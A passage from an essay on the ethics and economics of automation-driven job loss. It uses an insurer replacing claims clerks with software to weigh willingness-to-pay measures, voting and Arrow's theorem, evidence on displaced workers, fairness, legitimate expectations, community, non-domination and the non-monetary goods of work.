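Sagoff argues that asking citizens how much they would pay for a policy they believe is right is a category mistake, like asking for the address of the average American family. A want is a fact about a person, but a judgement can be correct or mistaken, so the proper response to a judgement is to ask for reasons. Economists who think policy should be efficient argue for that belief and don't offer to pay for it. He thinks everyone else's beliefs about policy deserve the same treatment.

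Suppose the insurer's customers think the layoffs are unfair and would pay an average of $25 each, or $25m in total, to prevent them. Adding this to the costs turns the software's $20m surplus into a $5m loss. Customers with the same reasons but less money might offer only $10 each, and the software would then show a $10m surplus. The offers reflect how strongly customers hold their belief and how much they can spend on it, but not whether the belief is right.

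US law has sometimes put a decision by elected legislators ahead of a comparison of costs and benefits. In 1981 textile manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to reject a strict limit on cotton dust in mills, arguing that its costs exceeded its benefits. The Court ruled against them, five to three. It held that Congress had already decided to put workers' health first, as far as was feasible, so the regulator did not need a cost-benefit analysis.

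In *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving*, the economist Kopp replies that citizens' judgements are simply preferences. Economists use the term for what people want their society to be like as well as for their tastes in coffee and tea. People also trade their principles against other things. Kopp has an ethical preference for giving to charity, but he gives less in hard times because he also has to provide for his children. He argues that a commitment behaves like any other preference if people scale it back when keeping it means giving up more.

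Kopp is right that people make such trades, and a government that ignored costs would serve its citizens badly. But these trades show only how much a belief matters to the person who holds it. A poorer customer's smaller offer doesn't make the reasons behind it worse. Kopp himself says that welfare requires equity as well as efficiency, and adding up people's offers doesn't show what is equitable.

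Russell Keat (1994) raises a different objection in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, though he agrees with many of Sagoff's conclusions. Sagoff once asked his students about a ski resort that Disney wanted to build in a near-wilderness. Many said they would visit it, yet almost all opposed building it, and Sagoff took this as a conflict between consumers and citizens. Keat points out that the students could also have considered everyone else who would enjoy the resort. Citizens can believe that a good society gives its members plenty to consume, so people who vote as citizens will not necessarily side with the clerks. They might vote for the insurer's software because a million people would pay less for insurance, and that is as much a judgement about the public good as a vote to help the clerks. Michael Munger, in *Citizen or Consumer?*, also questions the contrast between selfish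 consumers and idealised citizens.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, in *Regulation in a Liberal State*, describes some of the goals citizens might have in mind. He lists four *non-commodity values* that regulation can serve:

- *aspiration*, the ability to examine one's aims and find more worthwhile ones
- *diversity*, a variety of surroundings in which people can discover different ways of living
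- *mutuality*, concern that other people also have adequate opportunities
- *civic virtue*, taking an active part in shared decisions

He argues that measures of willingness to pay miss these values because they treat a collective good as something each person buys and uses alone. A clerk may be able to say what her own job is worth to her, but she would find it much harder to put a price on living in a town that offers many kinds of work, since she can't buy such a town by herself.

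Critics can object that a state which promotes these values favors some citizens' ways of life over others and makes some people pay for what others prefer. Stewart takes this danger seriously, and his example of an illegitimate transfer is trucking regulation that limits entry to the industry, raises prices and gives truckers monopoly profits. A law protecting claims clerks could look much the same to people whose premiums it raises.

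He answers that regulation can stay fair if it adds to people's options. A public television channel that shows Shakespeare adds an option, while a rule that every channel must show Shakespeare in prime time does not. He also prefers to fund such goals through taxes rather than make the regulated firms bear the whole cost, and he finds the case for regulation weakest where there is no serious market failure. By these standards, a tax-funded retraining programme is easier to defend than a ban on claims software.

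### Goods that markets may change

Anderson (1990), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, asks which goods people should buy and sell. She notes that people have challenged the treatment of labour as a commodity since capitalism began. According to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout, she holds that selling some goods can make it impossible to value them in other ways. Market goods suit people who deal with each other impersonally, each for their own benefit. The market responds to what they want, whatever their reasons, and anyone who is dissatisfied leaves ("exit") instead of arguing for a change ("voice").

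She thinks public parks and schools are different because citizens share them and should have a say in how they work. If a town sells its park to a company, unhappy visitors can stop coming but can no longer vote on how to run it. Similarly, under market norms, a clerk who objects to the software can resign and a customer who objects can switch insurers, but neither has a say in the decision.

In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski attack what they call semiotic objections, which claim that selling certain things expresses the wrong attitude. They argue that what a sale expresses depends on custom, and that people can revise a custom that gets in the way of useful trades. This is a good reply to the view that wages are inherently degrading, but it is less effective against Anderson's point about voice, which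 concerns what people can do rather than what a sale symbolises. Anderson's argument supports giving workers a say more than it supports any particular outcome, since an insurer could consult its clerks, listen carefully and still install the software.

Satz also asks whether a market leaves people able to live together as equal citizens. Her main example is school vouchers. Parents reasonably seek the best for their own children, but their separate choices can divide schools by class and race, and no single parent can prevent this. On work, she cites the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba, whose 1960s study of five countries found that people whose employers consulted them felt more able to deal with government. Satz therefore supports trade unions and worker representatives on company boards.

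The study doesn't show whether consultation makes people confident or confident people get jobs in which employers consult them. Another objection is that inequality is the real problem, so governments should redistribute income and leave particular markets alone. Satz partly agrees, since she favours strengthening workers through a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings. But redistribution wouldn't solve the problem she raises about schools, because parents with equal incomes could still sort their children by race.

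Her argument doesn't clearly favour keeping the clerks' jobs either. If checking claims all day dulls people's minds, as Adam Smith feared, the software might do more for equal citizenship than the jobs did, provided the clerks find better work.

### The clerks' case goes to a vote

Suppose the million customers and the 200 clerks who lose out vote on the $40 charge. Each customer gains $60 without it and $20 with it, so if everyone votes in their own financial interest, the charge loses 1,000,000 to 200.

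The vote count would be the same if each clerk stood to lose $10m. Their losses would then total $2bn, against a $60m gain for customers, and the software would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. A ballot records which side a voter is on but not how much the voter has at stake. Willingness to pay does reflect the stakes, though wealth distorts it. Equal votes therefore prevent the rich from outbidding the poor, but they don't protect a small group from being outvoted by a large one.

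The clerks would be safer if customers voted based on fairness. They would need 499,901 customers to vote with them for a majority. Each would be voting to give up $40 of a $60 gain, which is not an enormous sacrifice.

Even self-interested people might support the charge if they voted early enough. Before anyone knows whose work software will take over, each voter might face a one-in-5,000 chance of losing $200,000. That is an average loss of $40, equal to the charge, so anyone who dislikes risk would want the charge as insurance. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) explains constitutions as a similar agreement made in advance. But by the time claims software is on sale, the customers know that it threatens someone else's work.

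Rights protect the clerks without depending on the majority's goodwill at each vote. A constitution could guarantee notice or severance pay that an ordinary majority cannot take away. The strongest right would be a veto for everyone, and Buchanan and Tullock regard unanimous agreement as the only real measure of improvement. With that veto, customers would have to offer the clerks at least $200,000 each, and any charge between $40 and $60 could pass. But a single clerk could hold out for most of the remaining $20m, and getting a million people to agree would take a great deal of time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that consent is hard to obtain, so people may rationally accept less demanding rules for everyday decisions.

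Vote trading lets a minority win on an issue it cares about more than others do. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of the same book, argues that a general model of majority rule has to include it. For example, a legislature might have three members, who represent the clerks' town, a farming district and a suburb. Compensation is worth $40m to the town and costs the other two districts $20m each. A flood barrier is worth $25m to the farming district and costs the other two $15m each. Without a trade, each measure would lose by two votes to one. If the members for the town and the farming district support each other's measures, both pass. The town gains $25m overall and the farming district gains $5m, but the suburb loses $35m. The deal protects the clerks at the expense of another minority, and it funds a barrier that costs $5m more than it is worth.

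A union could bargain with the insurer before there is any law to vote on, and it could speak for the clerks when officials write rules. Stewart reports that US courts tried to promote this kind of representation in regulatory agencies. But organisation also helps groups like the truckers in his example win favours at the expense of scattered customers.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even well-meaning voters may have no consistent collective view. Ana, Ben and Cora must choose whether to delay the software, allow it and compensate the clerks, or do nothing.

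| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Delay | Compensate | Do nothing |
| Ben | Compensate | Do nothing | Delay |
| Cora | Do nothing | Delay | Compensate |

Each of these rankings makes sense. Ana wants to keep the jobs for as long as possible. Ben wants to help the clerks without delaying the software. Cora dislikes intervention but prefers a temporary delay to a new charge.

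Ana and Cora prefer delay to compensation, Ana and Ben prefer compensation to doing nothing, and Ben and Cora prefer doing nothing to delay. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy wins, two of the three citizens would rather have one of the others. If they vote on the policies in pairs, the option that enters last always wins. For example, if delay first faces compensation, delay wins but then loses to doing nothing. If compensation first faces doing nothing, compensation wins but then loses to delay. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore has a lot of power.

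Disputes over dividing money are especially prone to cycles. If three equal groups vote on how to share $60m and each cares only about its own share, two of them can reject an equal split and take $30m each. The third can then offer one of the two $40m and keep $20m for itself. The group left with nothing can make a similar offer, and the cycle can continue because there is always another division that would give two of the groups more.

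Arrow wanted to know whether a better voting rule could avoid such problems. In its standard form, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a single social ranking. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever rankings people have. If it places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C.
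- If everyone prefers A to B, it places A above B.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B. This is called *independence*.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever anyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the consistency condition because it can produce cycles. A points system avoids cycles but fails the independence condition. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three voters rank doing nothing first, compensation second and delay third. Two others rank compensation first, delay second and doing nothing third. Compensation beats doing nothing by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters then move delay to the bottom, doing nothing wins by 8 to 7, even though no voter has changed how they rank it against compensation.

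The main step of the proof uses the pattern of preferences in the table. Suppose Ana and Ben can settle any question on which they agree. Both prefer compensation to doing nothing, so the social ranking must place compensation higher. If it also places delay above doing nothing, Ana prevails over the other two. If it doesn't, doing nothing ranks at least as high as delay, so consistency requires compensation to rank above delay, and Ben prevails over the other two. Because of independence, whoever prevails does so on that pair of options regardless of what people think of the third option, and further steps extend this power to every pair. In a larger electorate, repeating the argument shrinks the group that can settle everything until only one person, a dictator, is left.

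The theorem shows that voters' preferences don't always add up to a single "will of the people" that a good enough voting system could discover. Majorities can still have a clear view. If the only issue is how long to delay the software, and each voter prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. The vote on the $40 charge also had no cycle, and its result was clear, though arguably unfair.

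Arrow's theorem also does not show that markets are better than voting. It applies to any method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking, and Scitovsky showed that the Kaldor-Hicks test can likewise be inconsistent, favoring both a change and its reversal. Markets avoid the problem by letting people trade what they already own, without ranking whole social outcomes. A government could also avoid it by considering how much each person stands to gain or lose, but that would require comparisons between people, which Robbins considered unwarranted.

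Buchanan thought inconsistency in collective choices might even be desirable, because when citizens disagree about ultimate goals, a government can impose consistency only by coercing a minority. Buchanan and Tullock add that politics is usually a way to reconcile different interests rather than to find a truth that everyone would accept if they were well informed. This seems to conflict with Sagoff's picture of citizens who argue about what is right, but both accounts are partly true. Deciding how to divide $60m is largely a matter of settling conflicting interests, but people can also reason about whether the clerks have a fair claim to some of it.

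### Why a vote might bind the people who lose it

If there is often no single popular will, democratic decisions need some other source of authority. One view is that only results matter. The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that nobody has a right to political power apart from the good that comes from their having it. On this view, if a panel of experts would treat the clerks more justly than voters would, the panel should decide.

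Ana, Ben and Cora disagree about which result is best, so telling them to choose the best one does not settle anything. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that when people disagree like this, a society can publicly treat them as equals by giving each of them an equal say. If Ana loses the vote, she can at least see that nobody's opinion counted for more than hers. That would not be true if the decision were left to an expert panel, or to a market in which Cora had ten times Ana's income.

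The losers have more reason to accept a decision if the winners explain it. Sagoff says that respecting people includes listening to their views and responding intelligently. A legislature that rejects compensation after a public debate has to tell the clerks why they should bear the loss, and they can challenge the answer. If the decision came only from a count of 1,000,000 to 200, the clerks would get no explanation.

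People who lose a vote can also try again at the next election, though this helps them less if they suffer lasting harm before then. A later parliament could repeal a one-year notice requirement or introduce compensation, but it couldn't give back five years of a clerk's career.

It is also worth less to people who have no chance of ever winning, and 200 clerks among a million customers may never have one. This is a reason to limit what majorities may do. Sagoff himself thinks that a majority may turn its moral beliefs into law only within a system of civil and political rights.

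Results matter, then, but they aren't all that matters. If voters with an equal say kept sacrificing the same small group, its members would have little reason to respect the outcome. Within fair limits, though, people can have a duty to obey a law they think is wrong. The insurer has to give a year's notice if parliament requires it, and the clerks can't simply take the money if parliament rejects compensation.

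## Fairness, security and independence as reasons to intervene

Citizens may have the authority to delay the insurer's software or to make customers compensate the clerks, but they still need a reason to do either. The main possible reasons under premise 2 are a fair distribution of gains and losses, security, community, and independence from other people's power. How much intervention these reasons can justify depends partly on how badly displacement hurts people.

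### How much displaced workers lose

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) produced the best-known estimate in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. They used quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to study people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and then left while it was shedding much of its workforce. A firm that cuts a third of its staff loses good workers as well as weak ones, so it is reasonable to compare these people with long-serving workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings started to fall before they left. About six years after they left, their earnings were still down by some 25 percent, and losses were large even among those who had found work in similar firms.

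A clerk earning $40,000 who lost 25 percent of her pay for twenty years would lose $200,000, the figure in the insurer example. But 25 percent is probably towards the high end, because Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing at the time and long-serving workers have more to lose than recent recruits.

Losing a job also seems to shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after displacement and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that later increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Most of that loss comes from the smaller, lasting increase, because few men die at 40 and doubling a low risk for a year adds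 little. The researchers checked whether firms had laid off their less healthy workers, but this did not explain the result. Men whose earnings fell further also had larger increases in mortality.

The damage from job loss varies a great deal between countries. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Antoine Bertheau, Edoardo Acabbi, Cristina Barceló and colleagues, 2023) applied the same research design to seven European countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job. France and Austria were in between. Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on training and job search, but the seven countries differ in too many other ways to show that this spending explains the smaller losses.

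None of these studies isolates the effect of automation, which may hurt people less than a plant closure does. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and colleagues (2023) followed Dutch workers whose employers had made unusually large investments in automation. Over five years, these workers lost an average of about a tenth of one year's pay. That average includes many who kept their jobs, so a few may have lost far more.

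The Kaldor-Hicks sum of gains and losses includes much of the harm from job loss. Lost pay counts in full. The risk of an early death counts as the amount the person would pay to avoid it, so the same risk counts for less if the person is poor. *The Intergenerational Effects of Worker Displacement* (Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens, 2008) found that Canadian men whose fathers had lost their jobs when firms closed earned about 9 percent less as adults than similar men whose fathers had not. Because children can't pay to prevent such a loss, it counts only as much as their parents would have paid to prevent it.

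Other losses are offset by someone else's gain. Bertheau and colleagues trace a substantial part of the fall in wages to the fact that some employers pay more than others for similar workers. If $50,000 of a clerk's loss is a premium of this kind, her former employer or its customers now keep that money, and the country as a whole is no poorer. An objection to this part of her loss therefore has to be about who ended up with the money.

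### Fair distribution

On one common view of fair distribution, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. John Rawls's *difference principle*, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is a stricter version. Once certain basic rights and opportunities are secure, it allows social and economic inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged members of society.

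Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions rather than for single decisions by companies. In a labour transition, applying it would mean choosing the system of taxes, benefits, schools and employment law that gives the least advantaged the best lifetime prospects. That system might well let the insurer install its software, provided enough of the gain reaches the least advantaged.

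The clerks may not be among the worst off. A clerk whose lifetime wealth has fallen from $500,000 to $300,000 is still better off than a cleaner who never had more than $200,000. If the government has a limited sum to spend, it should go to the cleaner under the difference principle. Displaced workers have a claim under this principle if they are poor, but they have no extra claim for having been displaced.

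Aaron James, a philosopher who writes about international trade, offers them that extra claim. In *Fairness in Practice*, James (2012) treats trade as a shared practice that countries keep up for their mutual benefit. He argues that the practice is fair only if it compensates the people it harms and divides the gains equally, with some exceptions in favour of developing countries. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reasons that economists recommend free trade because it raises national income, but that this gives an unemployed factory worker no reason to accept it unless she receives part of that income. On this view, a country that trades freely must also provide social insurance.

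The same reasoning applies quite well to technology. Dividing the net gain from the insurer's software equally would repay the clerks' losses and then give everyone, clerks included, about $20, which is almost exactly what the $40 charge does.

The gains from a large economic change can be more than enough to compensate the people who lose from it. Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, cites an estimate by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that trade with China raised American consumers' purchasing power by $411,464 for each job it displaced, in industries where average pay was about $40,000 a year. Wong points out that the people who lost those jobs are unlikely to be the ones who gained most.

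To decide who has been harmed by trade, James compares a person's prospects with those she would have had if her country had closed itself to trade around the time of her birth. Barry (2014), in *The regulation of harm in international trade*, objects that nobody can estimate this, since a closed Mexico could have developed in many different ways. Barry also imagines a Mexican maize farmer who lived decently before the North American free trade agreement and now struggles, but who would have been poorer still in a closed economy. By James's test, oddly, the agreement did not harm him. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Notice of Aaron James, Fairness in Practice*, also doubt that the closed economy can serve as a benchmark.

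For the clerks, the equivalent would be a country that stopped adopting labour-saving machines around the time they were born. They would almost certainly be poorer there, so they would have no complaint about losing $200,000. It makes more sense to ask how they would have fared without this particular software. But by that comparison, a rival insurer that loses customers to the cheaper policies also has a complaint, and few people think customers owe its shareholders anything.

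The case for intervention is harder to make when the people who lose their jobs are rich. Suppose the software replaces 200 senior underwriters, each with lifetime wealth of $3m, and each loses $200,000. The million customers have only $300,000 each and gain $60 as before. If welfare depends on the logarithm of wealth, customers gain 200 units of welfare and the underwriters lose about 14. The $40 charge would reduce customers' welfare by 133 units to prevent the underwriters' loss of 14, so anyone who gives priority to the worse off should reject it.

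James's method gives a different answer, at least at first. It compares individuals' complaints one pair at a time and looks for the rule that leaves the smallest complaint. In welfare terms, one underwriter's loss is roughly 500 times as large as one customer's loss from the $40 charge, so the comparison favors the underwriters even though they are ten times as rich as the customers.

James does make an exception for privileged people, who he argues have no reasonable objection to a loss that significantly benefits those who have less. Barry agrees with the exception but thinks it comes from a wider theory of distributive justice, not from James's own principle. It's also unclear whether $60 is a significant benefit to anyone. A sensible government could accept that people who lose out to a change that benefits others have some claim to compensation, and that being rich weakens that claim.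 That would favour capped compensation, as in many existing systems of unemployment benefits.

Fairness also leaves open what form the help should take. Rawls measures advantage by several goods, including income and positions of responsibility. Retraining gives a clerk a better chance of a responsible job, while a larger benefit gives her more money. Arneson pointed out that we can't use the difference principle to choose between them until somebody decides how much each good counts. The philosopher Martin O'Neill would leave this weighting to democratic legislatures. That is reasonable if several weightings are equally just, though a majority could also choose an unjust one.

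Neither Rawls nor James gives much support to slowing the software's adoption. Fairness is mainly a reason to share the gains, and delay reduces the gains available to share. Fairness is a reason for delay only if the losers will otherwise get nothing, or if they lose something that money can't replace.

### Security and legitimate expectations

People plan their lives around what they expect to happen. The clerk took out a mortgage and sent her children to the local school because she thought there would be work. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that laws should protect expectations that earlier laws had created. He also thought that people suffer a particular pain when they lose something they counted on, worse than when they fail to receive something they never expected. In a labour transition, this is a reason to give early notice and to apply new rules to future workers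 before present ones.

A measure of efficiency can include disappointment, since people would pay to avoid it. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain expectations create a claim, so that disappointing them needs a justification even when doing so produces a larger total gain.

In Rawls's version, people who have done their share under just institutions are entitled to what those institutions promised them. This protects the clerk's unpaid wages and her pension, but probably not her trade, because workers in a labour market are paid for work that employers want, with no promise that the demand will last.

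The philosopher Alexander Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, has a different test. He deals with expectations about what public agencies will do, and holds that they are legitimate if and only if the agency was responsible for creating them, after it had taken on the job of deciding the matter. The agency then has a duty to fulfil them unless something more important outweighs it. An agency can create an expectation in three ways, which the clerks' trade can illustrate:

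- *intentionally*, as when a labour ministry promises income support to anyone who trains for claims work and later loses the job
- *negligently*, as when the ministry has always paid such support, knows that it is about to stop, and fails to warn people
- *inadvertently*, as when the ministry has consulted the clerks before earlier changes and they come to expect that it will consult them again

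According to Brown, it doesn't matter whether the expectation rests on a law or whether what people expect is just. Brown adds that agencies may still change course for the public good if they pay adequate compensation.

This theory does not help the clerk if the market is all that changed. She expected her employer to go on needing her, but no agency told her that it would. Legislators wrote the rules that let the insurer dismiss her, but Brown's test is who created her expectation.

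That is a sound account of what officials owe to people they have misled, but a poor account of security. Suppose two clerks have the same mortgage and lose the same income, but one chose the work because of a ministry's promise and the other answered an advertisement. Only the first has a claim. Brown also accepts that an expectation may not be legitimate if officials took reasonable steps to warn people that the law might change, so a government could prevent most claims by printing such a warning on every leaflet.

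Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, discusses people who lose out when the law changes, such as coal workers under climate policy. He argues that existing theories, whether based on legitimate expectations, property, efficiency or justice, are inadequate and tend to recommend either full protection or none. He would instead weigh fairness and people's wellbeing case by case, which he thinks usually favours giving people the time and means to adapt, without guaranteeing what they had before.

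Green writes about legal change, but his concern for wellbeing also applies to market changes. A 55-year-old clerk needs time and training just as much whether she lost her job because of a statute or software. However, any special responsibility a government has for losses it caused does not extend to losses caused by the market.

Hayek denied that people are entitled to keep a position the market no longer rewards. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he argued that a market can adapt to new facts only by disappointing some people's expectations. When pay for claims work falls, young people have a reason to learn something else, and a government that props up that pay draws them into a trade with no future. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he added that protecting one group's income makes everyone else's less secure. If the insurer can't dismiss its clerks, it will hire fewer people, and a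 clerk who loses her job elsewhere will find it harder to get hired there.

Adler's *Legal Transitions* describes a similar argument by the legal economist Louis Kaplow about changes in the law. Kaplow argued that compensation weakens people's incentive to anticipate a desirable change, and that people can cover the risk themselves where insurance markets work well. The point about incentives is strong for a company deciding whether to build another coal plant, but weaker for a clerk who chose her trade at 20 and could not have foreseen the software. She also couldn't have bought insurance against it.

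Hayek argues persuasively against a right to keep one's trade. His argument is much weaker against a year's notice or a temporary income, because neither hides the fact that claims work is disappearing. He himself accepted that a government could guarantee everyone a minimum income outside the market. Security is therefore a stronger reason to protect the clerk's ability to make new plans than to protect her current job.

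### Losses to families and towns

A layoff can destroy things that no individual owns. A town with a large employer may have a full school, a football club and neighbours who look after each other's children. Residents keep these things going together, and none of them could sell their share. A union that bargains for the employer's clerks has no reason to ask for anything to protect them.

Displacement seems to weaken social ties. *Job Displacement and Social Participation over the Lifecourse* (Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard, 2008) draws on more than 45 years of data on people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who lost a job in their prime earning years were less likely to take part in social and community groups afterwards. The study found no such effect among those displaced close to retirement. Lower income and poorer mental health explained very little of the difference,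 which suggests that cash benefits alone would not have prevented it.

In *When Work Disappears*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2019) compared parts of the United States that faced more or less competition from imported manufactures. Where imports cut the number of manufacturing jobs for men, fewer young people married or had children, and a larger share of children grew up in poor households with a single parent. People can disagree about whether fewer marriages are a loss, but the rise in child poverty plainly is, and the children had no part in the decisions that led to it.

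The value of community therefore gives a government reason to care about how job losses are spread across places and over time. Two hundred layoffs may force several schools and clubs to close in a small town but none in a large city. Phasing in the layoffs could give the town time to attract another employer before families start to leave.

To separate community from fairness, suppose that customers compensate all 200 clerks in full, so that none is worse off, and that the clerks all move away. After they and their families leave, 4,500 of the town's 5,000 people remain, and each loses $5,000, for a total of $22.5m. That is more than the software's $20m surplus, so the software now seems to fail the Kaldor-Hicks test.

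An economist would first check whether anyone gained from these losses. If $2,000 of each resident's loss is a fall in their house's value, future buyers gain the same amount, $9m in total. The net loss to the town is then $13.5m, and the software still passes by $6.5m. The remaining damage is an *external cost*, a harm to third parties that the insurer has no reason to consider. Ignoring it is already inefficient, so a government that acts for this reason isn't sacrificing efficiency.

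The sum would still leave out some losses. Children who will grow up in the town can't offer money for its school, and residents who have adjusted to the decline may no longer offer much to reverse it. Wong makes the related point that a society shows respect in how its members treat the unemployed, and that a government can't distribute respect as it does money.

These are real losses, but they may not justify protecting a particular town. Its residents have no more right to a thriving high street than people in a town whose employer closed ten years ago, and those people would now pay higher premiums to help them. New technology also builds communities, usually elsewhere, but the people who would have lived in them don't yet have local institutions to represent them. Some of the town's young people may be glad to leave. The value of community best supports help that residents can direct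 themselves, such as money to keep the school open while pupil numbers recover, because that help doesn't depend on the insurer keeping work that software does more cheaply.

### Independence from other people's power

Republican political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, defines freedom as *non-domination*. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases, without answering for it. A slave with a kind master may never suffer interference, but she is still unfree because he could interfere whenever he chose.

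Walters, in *On the Efficiency Objection to Workplace Democracy*, applies this to employment with the example of David, a young immigrant who works six days a week in a Californian slaughterhouse. His boss threatens to fire anyone who complains. The law allows David to quit at any time, and the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz concluded that because workers have this freedom, a firm has no more authority over them than a shop has over its customers. But David can't afford to move, and he is too tired to look for other work. Republican theorists reply that he needs to be able to leave at a reasonable cost, and many add that he also needs a say in how the firm works.

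A mass layoff reduces that ability for people who keep their jobs as well as for those who lose them. Suppose the insurer keeps ten clerks for difficult claims. With 200 former colleagues looking for work nearby, the ten will be more reluctant to refuse unpaid overtime. Wages may reflect some of this effect, but not how often the clerks keep quiet.

In a labour transition, non-domination requires an income between jobs that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill, and perhaps a say in how employers introduce new technology. An opinion piece in The New Republic goes further, arguing that displaced workers should own a share of the capital that replaced them. Ownership would give them an income that no manager can withdraw. A stake in a broad fund would be safer than shares in their former employer, because a clerk who held those shares could lose her job and her savings in the same bad year.

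The difference between non-domination and efficiency is clearest when nobody loses any money. Suppose the insurer replaces the clerks but keeps paying each of them her old salary as a gift, which it can stop at any time. A clerk who is certain the payments will continue would pay nothing to have them guaranteed, so there is no loss as measured by willingness to pay. But she would probably hesitate to criticise the insurer in a local newspaper. A legal right to the same payment would remove this problem at no extra cost if the insurer meant to keep paying anyway.

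A legal right to the payment makes her depend on the state instead. Republican theorists answer that public power doesn't dominate people if it is accountable to them. But customers can easily outvote the clerks, so the payment would need constitutional protection.

Wong uses "domination" more broadly. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, he argues that large-scale unemployment can dominate workers by restricting their control over their own lives, even when no employer has done anything wrong. He holds that everyone who takes part in the system then shares a responsibility to remedy the situation. Wong is right that harm can warrant a remedy even when no one is to blame. But if no person or organisation holds power over the unemployed clerk, her problem is a lack of options, and more job openings would solve it, whereas the slaughterhouse worker also needs limits on what his boss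 may do.

Critics object that such limits are expensive. Walters quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who cites a study in which Germany's practice of putting workers on company boards reduced shareholder value by about 26 percent. Walters replies that efficiency is only a means and can't outweigh the respect people are owed. But that conclusion doesn't follow from efficiency being only a means. Cheaper insurance is also only a means, but a poor family may use the savings to pay for heating, and that family is owed respect too.

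A better reply is that the costs may be smaller than Cowen suggests. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded shortly before and after a 1994 reform that removed the requirement for worker directors from some new firms. Companies with worker directors invested, if anything, more in equipment and buildings, and paid about the same wages. The findings suggest that giving workers a minority of board seats does little harm to a firm, but may not give them much power.

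### The autonomy of groups

Groups can also lose autonomy by becoming dependent on others. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in March 2026 that people who reason mainly in economic terms overlook this. He defines autonomy, roughly, as the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue their plans even when others act against them. Economists usually ask what people would gain or lose from a small change, but Ngo thinks political power depends more on what would happen in the worst case, because whoever controls the worst case can influence everything else.

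He uses free trade as one example. Moving American factories abroad made goods cheaper, but it left even military supply chains dependent on China. It also shifted power within the United States, since manufacturing had been spread across far more states than finance or software. His other examples include land value taxes, which economists like because nobody can respond by producing less land. But a group that uses its building as a community centre would owe as much as a business on the same site, so it would have to find a steady income or leave. Under an income tax, the group could lower its bill by relying less on money.

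The reasoning in Ngo's essay also applies to layoffs, though they are not its subject. Suppose every insurer replaces its clerks with software from the same supplier. After ten years, nobody remembers how to check a claim by hand. The supplier can then raise its price for the work one clerk used to do from $15,000 to $40,000 or more, and the insurers lose their savings. It could also threaten to cut off any insurer that supports a law the supplier dislikes.

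Some readers of the essay objected that economics already covers much of this ground. The theory of repeated games explains threats and commitments, and research on trust and institutions won the 2024 Nobel prize. That is a fair defence of the discipline, though policy arguments often rely on much simpler models. Ngo looked up what prominent economists had written about recent US tariffs and found the results ambiguous. Some of them discussed dependence on China, but mostly in terms of how much each country could produce.

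Other readers asked whose autonomy was at stake. A tariff may make a country more independent, but it stops citizens from buying what they like from whom they like. One reader pointed out that a government could return land tax revenue to everyone in equal payments, which would let the community centre's members pay their share. Another complained that Ngo had not shown that land taxes harm autonomy more than the taxes they would replace. The question of whose autonomy is at stake also applies to automation, because a rule that keeps clerks in their jobs makes the insurer depend more on officials.

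The most useful objection for policy came from a reader who argued that a country can keep some industrial capacity more cheaply by paying for it directly than by restricting trade. The insurers could do the same. Keeping all 400 clerks costs customers $10m a year in lost savings. Keeping 20 of them, so that someone still knows how to do the work and can train others, costs $500,000, or 50 cents per customer. That would make it harder for the supplier to exploit the insurers' dependence on it, but it would do almost nothing for the other 380 clerks.

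## Whether the value of work can justify state action

An income, a year's notice and a legal right to support could make up for most of what the clerks lose through unfairness, insecurity or dependence, but none of these would give them work. If work is good for people in ways that pay is not, a government might have a reason to preserve or create jobs, even for clerks whose lost earnings it had fully replaced.

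### What work gives besides pay

People often say that work gives life meaning, but *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that they use the word inconsistently. The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, break it down into four goods:

- *excellence*, developing a skill and using it to do something well
- *social contribution*, doing something useful for other people
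- *community*, doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms
- *social recognition*, having other people's respect for what one does

A job can offer some of these without the others. A gravedigger makes an important contribution but may get no company or recognition. Before the 2008 crash, some people in finance had skill, colleagues and status but did useless or harmful work. A claims clerk might have all four. She can spot a false claim, she gets money to families after a fire, she has eaten lunch with the same people for ten years, and her neighbours ask for her advice.

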